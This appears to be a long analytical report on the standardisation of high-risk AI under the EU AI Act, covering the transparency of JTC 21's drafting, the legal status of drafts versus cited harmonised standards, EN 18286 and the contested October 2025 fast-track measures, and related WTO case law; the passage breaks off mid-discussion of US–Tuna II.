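CEN and CENELEC have a business reason to keep drafts private. Their members sell standards, and a free late draft that was almost identical to the final text would compete with the paid version. Privacy also lets engineers suggest bad ideas and drop them without their employers having to explain them to the press. And it keeps early text away from companies that might spend money on meeting a requirement that the group later deletes.

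The critics start with what the standards cover. Committees that write standards for toys or machinery settle technical questions about safety, but JTC 21 also has to decide what a provider must do about bias in an AI system that sorts job applicants. In *Bias baked in*, ETUC's Natalia Giorgi asked how anyone could technically translate human rights into standards. If the drafters are making such choices, the public has a stronger claim to observe the drafting.

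The public enquiry only partly meets this objection. It lets outsiders read the draft, but only after the working group has chosen the structure and settled most of its arguments. They can see that the draft allows one person to supervise several systems, but not that the group considered limiting the number or who argued against a limit.

The IETF works in the open, with named participants on public mailing lists, so standards can be developed without secrecy. But the IETF gives its finished documents away, and CEN and CENELEC would need another source of income if free drafts cut into sales. Publishing a list of affiliations would not reduce sales. Data protection is a more serious obstacle to publishing one, which CEN and CENELEC could reduce by naming organisations but not individuals. They would first have to collect the information. JTC 21 has shown that it can be more open than usual.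 In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen work items, a step he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee.

Anjinho was not convinced that the Commission's legal argument settled the question. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

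### The outcome

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to press the bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

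The European Ombudsman's office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory obtained official support for more openness, but no finding that the Commission had acted wrongly. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which was only to encourage CEN and CENELEC, and those bodies set their own confidentiality rules. The decision did not itself open JTC 21's minutes, membership list or working drafts to the public.

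## What EU law gives an approved standard and withholds from a draft

The Commission based its refusal to release JTC 21's drafts on a distinction made throughout EU product law between standards cited in the Official Journal and those that are not. Following a European standard gives a company no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it there, even if every national body has voted for the standard.

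### From request to presumption

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, and the AI Act together set out the steps.

| Step | Who acts | What a company gets by following the text |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission asks; CEN and CENELEC may decline | There is no text yet |
| Draft | Working group | No presumption; the text is not a standard |
| Approval | National members of CEN and CENELEC | A real European standard, but no presumption |
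| Assessment | The Commission | Still no presumption |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission, by a formal decision | Presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers |

The request now in force for high-risk AI is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It lists ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. Its deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after adoption, and CEN and CENELEC missed that date as well. The request expires on 28 February 2027. A standard counts as harmonised only if it is made in response to a request, so the Commission may have to extend or replace this one to cover any draft still unfinished by then.

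Drafters must state which of the Act's requirements each standard covers. If the Commission cites the standard, an annex will match its clauses to the articles of the Act. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements covered. A provider that follows a cited logging standard is presumed to meet the record-keeping requirements, but still has to show by other means that people can oversee the system properly.

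The European Commission's FAQ describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that a system for sorting job applicants keeps too few records. If the provider followed a cited standard, the authority has to show that the records fall short of the Act, but if the provider followed the same text while it was still a draft, the provider has to show that the same records are good enough. An authority with good evidence can still overturn the presumption.

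Citation can also spare a provider an outside assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one for face recognition, may assess the system itself only if it has applied cited standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise the system must be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A provider with only a draft to work from therefore has to pay for that assessment.

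The gap between approval and citation is easy to overlook, partly because people use the word "published" for both. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission later publishes a reference to it. EN 18286 was in this gap for part of 2026. Portail Qualité listed it as published in July, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the Commission cited it later in the year. In the meantime, a company could truthfully say that it followed a European standard, but authorities did not have to presume that it therefore met the legal requirements the standard covers.

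The scope of the presumption has been a little unclear. In the 2025 request, the European Commission described Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for high-risk systems. Yet Arthur Cox reports that EN 18286 gives a presumption for Article 17, the provider obligation on quality management. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amended the Act and postponed its high-risk obligations, supports the wider reading. It requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, and it mentions a presumption for provider obligations as well as system requirements.

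### How the Commission assesses a standard

The European Commission has to decide whether a standard guarantees the level of protection that the Act requires and whether it meets the terms of the request. It uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The criteria include the following:

- The requirements are coherent with EU law.
- The standard does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
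- The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are appropriate and reproducible, so that an assessor can verify compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company.

An invented clause from a human oversight standard might read "a suitably experienced person shall be able to intervene in good time". It would do badly on the checklist because "suitably" and "in good time" are open to interpretation, it includes no test, and experience concerns the company's staff rather than the system. A clause requiring the system to halt within two seconds of someone pressing a stop button would do much better, because an assessor can time it. But that clause does not cover whether the person will notice the problem and press the button, which is probably the harder part of oversight. The checklist favours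 requirements that an assessor can measure, and some of the Act's aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, are hard to measure.

The criterion about companies fits badly with quality management, because Article 17 is about how a provider organises its work and EN 18286 could hardly avoid covering that. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so the assessors presumably allowed for this.

For other product laws, the Commission often relies on outside specialists called HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, and the checklist was originally intended for them. For AI, it decided to use its own staff from two units of the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They had already tried out the same criteria in the February 2025 review of drafts.

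One of those units also supplies most of the officials who observe JTC 21. The Commission sees this as an advantage because, under the consultants, standards often reached the assessment with faults that led to rejection or further revision. But the unit may have to judge a text whose drafters took its advice, and its officials may find it awkward to reject that text.

The Commission can cite a standard in full, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. If it cited a logging standard but excluded the clause on how long to keep records, a provider that followed the whole document would get the presumption of conformity with the Act for everything except retention. A standard the Commission refuses to cite is still a European standard. Companies can buy it and write it into contracts, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

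### Formal objections and common specifications

Member states and the European Parliament can object under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. If the European Commission has already cited the standard, it decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If the objection comes before citation, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. A trade union or a company cannot file an objection, so it has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. In its 2025 request, the Commission urged public authorities to take part in the drafting, partly to avoid late objections.

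The Commission can also write requirements, called common specifications, under Article 41 of the AI Act. It can do so only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have declined the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that departs from the request or does too little to address fundamental rights concerns. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement and none expected within a reasonable time.

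A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption as one that follows a cited standard. The European Commission's FAQ is therefore not quite right to call the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", although it is comparing them with codes of practice, which do not carry it. A common specification is also harder to depart from than a standard, because the provider has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it repeals the overlapping part of the specification.

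CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, which satisfied one of the conditions for common specifications. But the European Commission wrote in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21, said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and promised to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, proposed dividing standard-setting between the standards bodies and the Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications, drafted more openly, where a provider's interests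 conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the subject is politically contested. They gave JTC 21's work on high-risk AI as a good example of work the Commission should oversee.

In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) takes a narrower view and would keep common specifications for well-defined exceptional cases. It also notes that European standards can build on ISO and IEC texts, which helps EU products reach foreign markets. A specification written by officials in Brussels might not build on those texts.

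Yeung and Shaw have a good argument about who should settle questions of rights, but Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications only after it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have failed to deliver a suitable one. The Commission would also need people to write the specifications, and JTC 21 has many more experts than the Commission had officials reviewing the drafts.

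### The two court rulings

The case of James Elliott Construction (C-613/14) began as a contract dispute in Ireland. A builder sued its supplier over stone aggregate that had damaged a building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for aggregates. In 2016 the Court held that it could, by the following reasoning:

1. The Court may interpret measures that implement EU legislation, even if a body outside the EU institutions wrote them.
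2. A harmonised standard is such a measure. A private body writes it, but the Commission requests it and monitors the work, and the legislation limits what it can contain.
3. Once the Commission has published the reference, the content of the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity.
4. A cited harmonised standard is therefore part of EU law.

After the ruling, the Commission tightened its procedures. It used to list references to standards in the C series of the Official Journal, which contains notices, but now cites each one in a decision published in the L series, which contains legislation.

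The second case, Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), was about access to standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, which the EU's law on access to documents allows unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

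In March 2024 the Court found that the public interest in disclosing the standards overrode the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access. It relied on the conclusion in James Elliott that cited standards are part of EU law. The rule of law requires free access to EU law, the Court reasoned, because people need to know their rights and obligations and may want to check whether a product complies. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection.

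### Whether the rulings reach drafts

The European Commission's 2026 argument about drafts closely follows the Court's reasoning in James Elliott, where a standard was part of EU law because its content decided who got the presumption of conformity. Nobody gets that presumption by following a draft, so the Commission argues that a draft has no legal effects and falls outside the 2024 ruling on free access.

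By this logic, the ruling also does not cover a finished standard until the Commission cites it. The public would have had no right under the ruling to a free copy of EN 18286 between its approval and its citation, when companies were deciding whether to follow it. In its 2025 request, the Commission wrote more loosely that standards adopted in response "may be subject to access to documents requests", without mentioning citation. This does not strictly contradict the later position, since anyone may submit a request and the Commission may refuse it, but a reader could have expected free access to begin at approval.

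Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint that the drafts would gain legal effect once cited and would affect fundamental rights, and that the Commission has a central role in producing them. It concluded that the Commission had a duty to make the drafting meet the standards of the rule of law and democracy. The group had also commissioned a lawyer's paper, which derived transparency and participation rights from the EU Treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

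The Commission's point about legal effects does not fully answer this. A bill before a parliament has no legal effect either, but few people would conclude that the parliament may debate it in secret. James Elliott also gives the group some support, because the Commission's control over the process was part of the Court's reason for treating the finished standard as EU law.

But the Court took that control to mean only that the Commission must supervise the work, not that standards bodies must open it to the public. The 2024 ruling protects people's ability to find out what rules apply to them, and a draft does not yet apply to anyone. The group wanted people to be able to watch the rules being made. For that it needs a principle of public participation, which neither judgment established for standards.

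Under the existing case law, the Commission probably has the better argument about access to drafts. Its argument is weaker on whether the drafting should be more open, because the enquiry comes late and outsiders cannot file formal objections. The Ombudsman's decision did not settle the legal question, since only the Court could do that.

### What a provider may do with a draft

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may comply with the Act by any adequate means, including by following a draft. The best legal use for a draft is as evidence of the state of the art. Under Article 8, compliance must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission's 2025 request defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and is "accepted as good practice in technology".

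A draft can help to show what experts consider good practice, but its weight depends on how many of them have accepted it. A draft on human oversight that national bodies have approved at the enquiry is fairly good evidence, while a working draft that only its authors have seen is poor evidence, even if its engineering is sound. If a draft failed at the enquiry, a provider that used it should check whether the objections were to the parts the provider followed.

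Suppose a provider designs its system's logs around the enquiry draft of a logging standard. The provider can identify the draft by number and date in its technical documentation, explain why the logs satisfy Article 12 of the Act (on record-keeping), and include test results. An authority may find this convincing, but it does not have to presume that the logs comply. The authority could also use the draft against a provider, for instance by asking why its system lacks a safeguard that most experts in the field had already agreed on. The provider could reply that the draft was not binding and that its own solution was just as good.

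If the Commission later cites the final standard, the provider can claim the presumption from then on, as long as its system meets the final text. The provider will have to compare the draft with the final text, because a change of a single word could matter.

Some providers can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements without an AI standard. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that also comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting those requirements if it fulfils certain conditions of that law. The delay to prEN 18282, JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, therefore matters less to these providers.

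### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems with the existing law. *Technical standards for businesses* (Eunews, 2026) reports that the proposal includes binding deadlines and would let the Commission send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission expects the average time to produce a standard to fall from six years to four.

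The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business organisations asked on 3 December 2026 for stronger representation of small firms.

Some of the changes would mainly write existing practice into law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission wants to clarify when it can use common specifications as a back-up. It would also set up free repositories of standards developed under EU law, to implement the Court's rulings on access. New transparency duties for standards bodies might make drafting a little more open, depending on what they require.

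The proposal could change the position of drafts more directly by allowing "interim outputs" to support conformity. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*, a Romanian report on the proposal, explains that this should help innovative products reach the market while the full standards are still being prepared. The effect depends largely on what "support" means. If authorities should consider an interim text as evidence, providers would be only slightly better off than now. If the text gives a presumption of conformity, it would have legal effects while still unfinished. By the Commission's own reasoning, it would then be part of EU law, and the public could claim free access to it.

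## EN 18286 and the dispute over skipping steps

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act. It was cited in the Official Journal a year after a working group agreed on the draft. In the week of that agreement, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21 could skip some of the usual steps to finish its standards sooner. Several of the people leading the drafting protested.

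### From working group to Official Journal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | JTC 21 approves the project |
| 14 October 2025 | Working Group 2 agrees unanimously on a draft |
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes and the draft misses both voting thresholds |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on formal approval closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, and publish it soon afterwards |
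| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

ETUC reported in its November 2025 newsletter that the working group was unanimous on the draft, which is more than consensus requires. But the same text failed three months later at the enquiry, where national committees made the decision. Many of their members may never have seen the draft before.

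When the enquiry opened, iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025) listed 31 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The standard came out about six months before that date, even though the enquiry had failed.

CEN and CENELEC almost certainly held a formal vote on EN 18286. Under the October measures, JTC 21 could skip that vote only if the enquiry was positive, and this one was negative. A later catalogue entry from iTeh Standards lists the stage as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", dated 11 June 2026. If the vote lasted the usual eight weeks, it opened around 16 April. The working group would then have had about twelve weeks to deal with the 1,288 comments, or more than 100 a week.

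Germany's public consultation opened after the European enquiry had closed in January. DIN published the draft in German and English on 20 February 2026, priced from €149.80, and took comments until 20 April. These comments came too late to influence Germany's vote in the enquiry. They could still have affected its vote on the revised text, but commenters had only the old draft to work from.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the legal effect to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

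### What EN 18286 covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that keeps their work in line with the law. In the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with all of providers' obligations under the Act. Smith notes that this definition surprises many people who have not worked with regulatory quality management.

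The draft covers an AI system from inception to retirement. Its opening clauses deal with identifying the legal requirements, planning how to meet them, documenting the work and assigning responsibility. Later clauses cover design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how a provider can consult people about the system's effects on their fundamental rights.

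Suppose a company sells employers a system for ranking job applicants and retrains the model every month. The clause on changes would apply to each new version, and the clause on monitoring after sale would apply to what the company learns from those employers. But a management standard does not set a limit on bias in the rankings, and JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on bias.

According to Smith, the drafters could not let providers choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the Commission does not accept requirements that leave such choices to the provider. They also had to avoid requirements unsuitable for small firms, since the Act says the quality system should be proportionate to the provider's size. The draft does not set separate rules for companies of different sizes. A company that already has a quality system, for example for medical devices, can add the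 new requirements to it instead of running a second system.

The scope of the standard changed between the enquiry and publication. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, but the final version leaves out "improvement". It also adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. The drafters may have dropped "improvement" to stay closer to the law, since Smith's list of Article 17's requirements does not include it. The French title now calls the AI Act a *règlement* (regulation) instead of a *loi* (law).

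Readers cannot tell from the scope whether the detailed requirements also changed, so a company that built its procedures on the October 2025 draft has to compare the full texts.

### The measures of October 2025

By September 2025, JTC 21 was well behind schedule. Its secretariat told national officials in a presentation that this was because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The secretariat had already shortened administrative steps and put more resources into the work.

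On 30 September, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects that did not serve the Commission's request. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, they allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive, and asked it to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped these two measures would make the standards available by the end of 2026.

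Committees could already skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, but here the boards planned for it across a whole set of standards before the countries had voted on any of them. According to CEN-CENELEC, the boards also decided that if JTC 21 skipped the vote, it would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

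Suppose a draft on human oversight passes its enquiry but receives 50 comments saying that one clause is unclear about who may stop the system. Normally the working group would rewrite the clause and the countries would vote on the new text. Under the October rule, JTC 21 would publish the unclear clause and fix it in the next version. Companies would have to work with the clause in the meantime, and the Commission might refuse to cite the standard.

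The rule also gives countries a reason to vote no. A country that likes a draft overall but wants one clause changed would usually vote yes and attach a comment. If a positive result means nobody will act on the comment before publication, the country has to help defeat the draft to get the change in time. Some countries may have voted against prEN 18286 for this reason, although the vote totals do not show their motives.

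About 20 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry on prEN 18286 and the end of the formal vote. With a slightly better result in January, JTC 21 could have published the standard months earlier, but it would have published the October 2025 text without addressing any of the comments. The defeat probably led to a better standard in this case.

### The protest and the reply

On 23 October 2025 the leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They objected to leaving the most delayed drafts to "handpicked experts", as the regulatory news service MLex put it in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that this broke the two bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

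CEN and CENELEC published a statement the same day. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) describes it as defending a departure from the usual consensus-based process. In the statement, CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary but did not go as far as admitting a departure from consensus, which they described as one of the principles that the decision had to balance against timely delivery. They also stressed that the drafting group would consist of experts already active in the work, that the working groups would receive each draft for final comments, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

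The complaint about internal rules has some basis. In an annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC quoted their own regulations, under which a public enquiry is "followed by a Formal Vote". But committees could already skip that vote, so this part of the plan was unusual mainly in its scale and its treatment of comments.

The drafting group was a bigger change. Small teams often write text for a working group, but the working group normally has to agree on it before it goes to enquiry. Under the October plan, the working groups would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC did not say that the groups had to agree with the text, or that the drafters had to act on the comments. If the drafters rewrote a clause that a project leader had spent two years negotiating, the project leader might be able to object only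 by commenting.

There were still good reasons to try it. The Commission had found in February 2025 that the drafts fitted together badly, and one small group working on six of them could use the same terms in all six. ETUC reported that Commission representatives at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, it made sense to have the most capable drafters work on the worst cases.

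But if the experts were slow because they disagreed, a smaller group would only postpone the argument until the enquiry. The working group for EN 18286 had completely settled its differences, and the countries still rejected the draft. A text that the working group had not agreed on would probably have met more opposition.

### Whether an enquiry can replace agreement in the working group

Consensus requires general agreement, no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important interest, and an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments. An enquiry provides much of the evidence of general agreement. The draft goes to 34 national bodies, anyone in those countries can comment, and a positive vote requires support from countries with most of the population. Neither a small drafting group nor a working group can provide that evidence.

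A positive vote is weaker evidence that there is no substantial opposition. Suppose all 34 members vote on the human oversight draft. Twenty of them, with 66% of the population, vote in favour, and the other 14 vote against because the draft lets one person supervise any number of systems. The draft passes with 59% of the members, but 14 countries objecting to the same important clause looks very much like substantial opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Trade unions and consumer groups, which have no vote, might object too.

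Under the usual procedure, the working group must respond to the 14 objections, and the countries then vote again in the formal vote. If the group handles the objections badly and two supporters change sides, support falls to 53% and the draft fails. Without the formal vote, supporters cannot change their votes, and the objections are left for the next version.

The enquiry can make up for a small drafting group only if the working group resolves the comments before publication. If the comments are postponed, nobody has to reconcile the conflicting arguments about the text that companies will use. Either of the October measures could be reasonable alone. A small group can write a good draft if others can still force changes to it, and skipping the formal vote does little harm when a working group has agreed on the text and the enquiry brings few serious objections. The project leaders were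 right that using both measures on the same draft removes too much of the process.

CEN and CENELEC could reply that a flawed standard is more useful than none, and that they had promised to start on a better version immediately. This is a fair argument about usefulness, but it does not make the flawed version a product of consensus. Revision also takes time, and companies that have built their procedures around the first version may resist changes.

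### How the plan changed

JTC 21's chair responded to the experts' concerns by writing an implementation plan with the project leaders and working group convenors. In Copenhagen, the committee then saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Its key lists comment resolution meetings and a "final validation" after the enquiry. This suggests the planners expected to deal with comments on at least some drafts before publication, though they may have kept the option of skipping the vote.

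ETUC's December 2025 newsletter also reports that the working groups were still revising their own drafts. Working Group 2 was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management text, and an editorial team had restarted work on conformity assessment. The small drafting group may have had a more limited role than the boards originally intended.

The Commission added its own assessment of every requested standard before the enquiry, using the kind of review that normally comes before citation. Catching legal problems early is especially valuable if there may be no later chance to correct the text. But the assessment can also cause delay. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft, the Commission asked for a series of improvements, and the drafters began rewriting the whole document. They hoped to finish resolving comments by the end of January 2026, but the enquiry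 did not open until May.

The case for emergency measures soon weakened. When the boards met in October, the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, so even the accelerated standards might have arrived a few months late. On 19 November the Commission proposed linking those requirements to the availability of standards and other support. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the requirements, and its recitals mention delays in preparing standards.

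The pressure for speed will probably continue. If the proposed Standardisation Regulation sets binding deadlines and committees keep missing them, CEN and CENELEC may struggle to keep such measures exceptional.

### The other drafts

EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The other drafts were at very different stages when JTC 21 drew up its new calendar, and several dates have since slipped.

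| Subject | Draft | State or plan in late 2025 | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft due in mid-December | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | One joint text, due for enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Three separate drafts in July 2026 |
| Logging, international text | ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry open | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
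| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Complete redraft | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Working draft expected by early 2026 | Working group still revising it in February 2026 |
| Bias | European draft | Working draft expected by early 2026 | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | European draft | Enquiry planned by February 2026 | Unpublished in July 2026 |

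Portail Qualité also lists EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, as published in 2026. That standard covers none of the subjects in the Commission's request, and its enquiry opened in September 2025, before the boards adopted their measures.

No AI Act standard is publicly known to have come out by the shortened route yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the publication of EN 18286, calls it the first standard in support of the Act, so no earlier one can have skipped the formal vote. EN 18286 did not go through the drafting group, because the standard's working group had already finished the text. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six delayed drafts in their October statement.

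The cybersecurity draft could in principle skip the formal vote if its enquiry was positive, but the forecast of publication in January 2027 does not depend on this. A 12-week enquiry from 7 May would have ended around 30 July, leaving more than five months, which is enough time to resolve comments and hold an eight-week vote. The forecast does mean that at least one standard will probably miss the boards' target of the end of 2026.

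ISO and IEC lead the work on the logging text, so the boards of CEN and CENELEC cannot shorten the procedure on their own. The international procedure also allows publication straight after the enquiry, however, if the draft needs no technical changes.

These gaps limit the value of EN 18286 to providers. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, along with procedures for data, monitoring and incident reporting. But the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, so until the Commission cites a standard on risk management, a provider must show separately that it satisfies Article 9. The October 2025 draft had no normative references (other documents that a user must apply to comply), so a company could follow it without waiting for the rest of the series.

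JTC 21 has tried to help companies prepare by writing a technical report on how the standards will fit together and what kinds of requirements to expect. The committee planned an enquiry on the report for early 2026, partly because it expected the standards to be late. In July 2026 the report was also still under development.

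## When trade law and US law count a non-consensus document

EN 18286 got its legal effect from a citation that counts only in the EU. Elsewhere, governments are subject to other rules about which texts they must take into account. The most widely shared are the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, which limit how far a country's product rules may depart from international standards. The agreements give some weight to late drafts and cover documents that never reached consensus.

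### The WTO agreement

Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), a "standard" is voluntary and a "technical regulation" is mandatory. Article 2.4, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers countries that need a technical regulation. If relevant international standards exist "or their completion is imminent", a country must use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for its regulation. It may depart from them only if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, such as protecting people's safety.

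Countries also benefit from following international standards. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the relevant standard and serves one of the objectives listed in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can rebut this presumption. The rule resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it protects a government against other governments instead of a company against an authority.

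The agreement covers products and how companies make them. It does not cover services or government purchasing, as the White House's budget office notes in Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016). A rule that AI-controlled forklifts must keep logs clearly falls under Article 2.4, but a rule about an online chatbot may not, because the provider arguably sells a service. For purchasing, a separate WTO agreement directs governments to base their specifications on international standards "where such exist", so drafts do not count there.

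### EC–Sardines

In a dispute over tinned fish, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, considered whether an international standard needs consensus. Its report, *European Communities* (2002), is usually known as EC–Sardines.

A 1989 European regulation allowed companies to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. That fish lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body of two United Nations agencies, had adopted a standard in 1978 that covered 21 species. The standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European fish but let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X could be a country, an area or a species. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*, and wanted to sell it in Europe as "Peruvian sardines". It complained that the regulation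 did not follow the Codex standard.

The EU (then the European Communities) replied that only standards adopted by consensus count under Article 2.4, and that the WTO panel had not checked whether this one had been. It relied on two sentences in a note to Annex 1.2, which defines "standard". According to the first, standards prepared by the international standardisation community "are based on consensus". The second reads: "This Agreement covers also documents that are not based on consensus." The EU took the second to mean documents from non-international bodies.

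The Appellate Body disagreed. Because the definition calls a standard a "document", the Appellate Body saw no reason to give the word a narrower meaning in the note. It took the word "also" to suggest that the last sentence was still about international bodies. It then compared the annex with ISO/IEC Guide 2, on which the annex draws. Guide 2 requires a standard to be "established by consensus", but the annex omits those words, and the Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators left them out on purpose.

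The comparison with Guide 2 is the strongest part of this reasoning, because the annex names the guide and its drafters must have known what they were omitting. The argument from "also" is weaker, since the word fits the EU's reading about as well. The EU would probably have lost the point anyway, because nobody had shown that the Codex standard lacked consensus. The record of the meeting that adopted it does not mention a vote.

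The Appellate Body limited its ruling to the TBT Agreement and left standards bodies free to require consensus under their own rules. It kept the rest of the definition, including the words "approved by a recognized body". A document can therefore be a standard in WTO law if a recognised body approves it by a narrow vote, but a working draft cannot be one before the body approves it, even if every expert present supports it.

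The EU also based an argument on an earlier draft of the Codex standard, which listed a fish's common name as an option separate from "X sardines". The final text put both in one clause. The EU argued that Codex rules allowed only editorial changes at that stage, so the final text had to mean the same as the draft, and a country could insist on a name without the word "sardines". The Appellate Body relied instead on the adopted wording, which was clearer in French. A company that tries to use an old draft to explain an unclear clause in a finished AI standard should expect similar difficulty.

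The EU also argued that it had used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation, because both reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species. The Appellate Body required "a very strong and very close relationship" between the two texts and held that a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is based on. A country also cannot choose among the relevant parts of the standard. The EU had kept the clause that favoured its own fish and ignored the one that allowed "Peruvian sardines", and it lost the case.

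### The six principles and US–Tuna II

In 2000 the WTO's TBT committee, on which every member has a seat, adopted six principles for developing international standards. As NIST summarises them, a standards body should work transparently, be open to participants, stay impartial and seek consensus, make effective and relevant standards, keep its work coherent, and help poorer countries take part. WTO members therefore expect a standards body to seek consensus, even though the definition of a standard does not require it.

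The panel in EC–Sardines had described the principles as a statement of preference that did not control the meaning of Article 2.4. The Appellate Body gave them more weight in US–Tuna II in 2012. The United States had restricted the use of "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rules on the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), to which both countries belonged.

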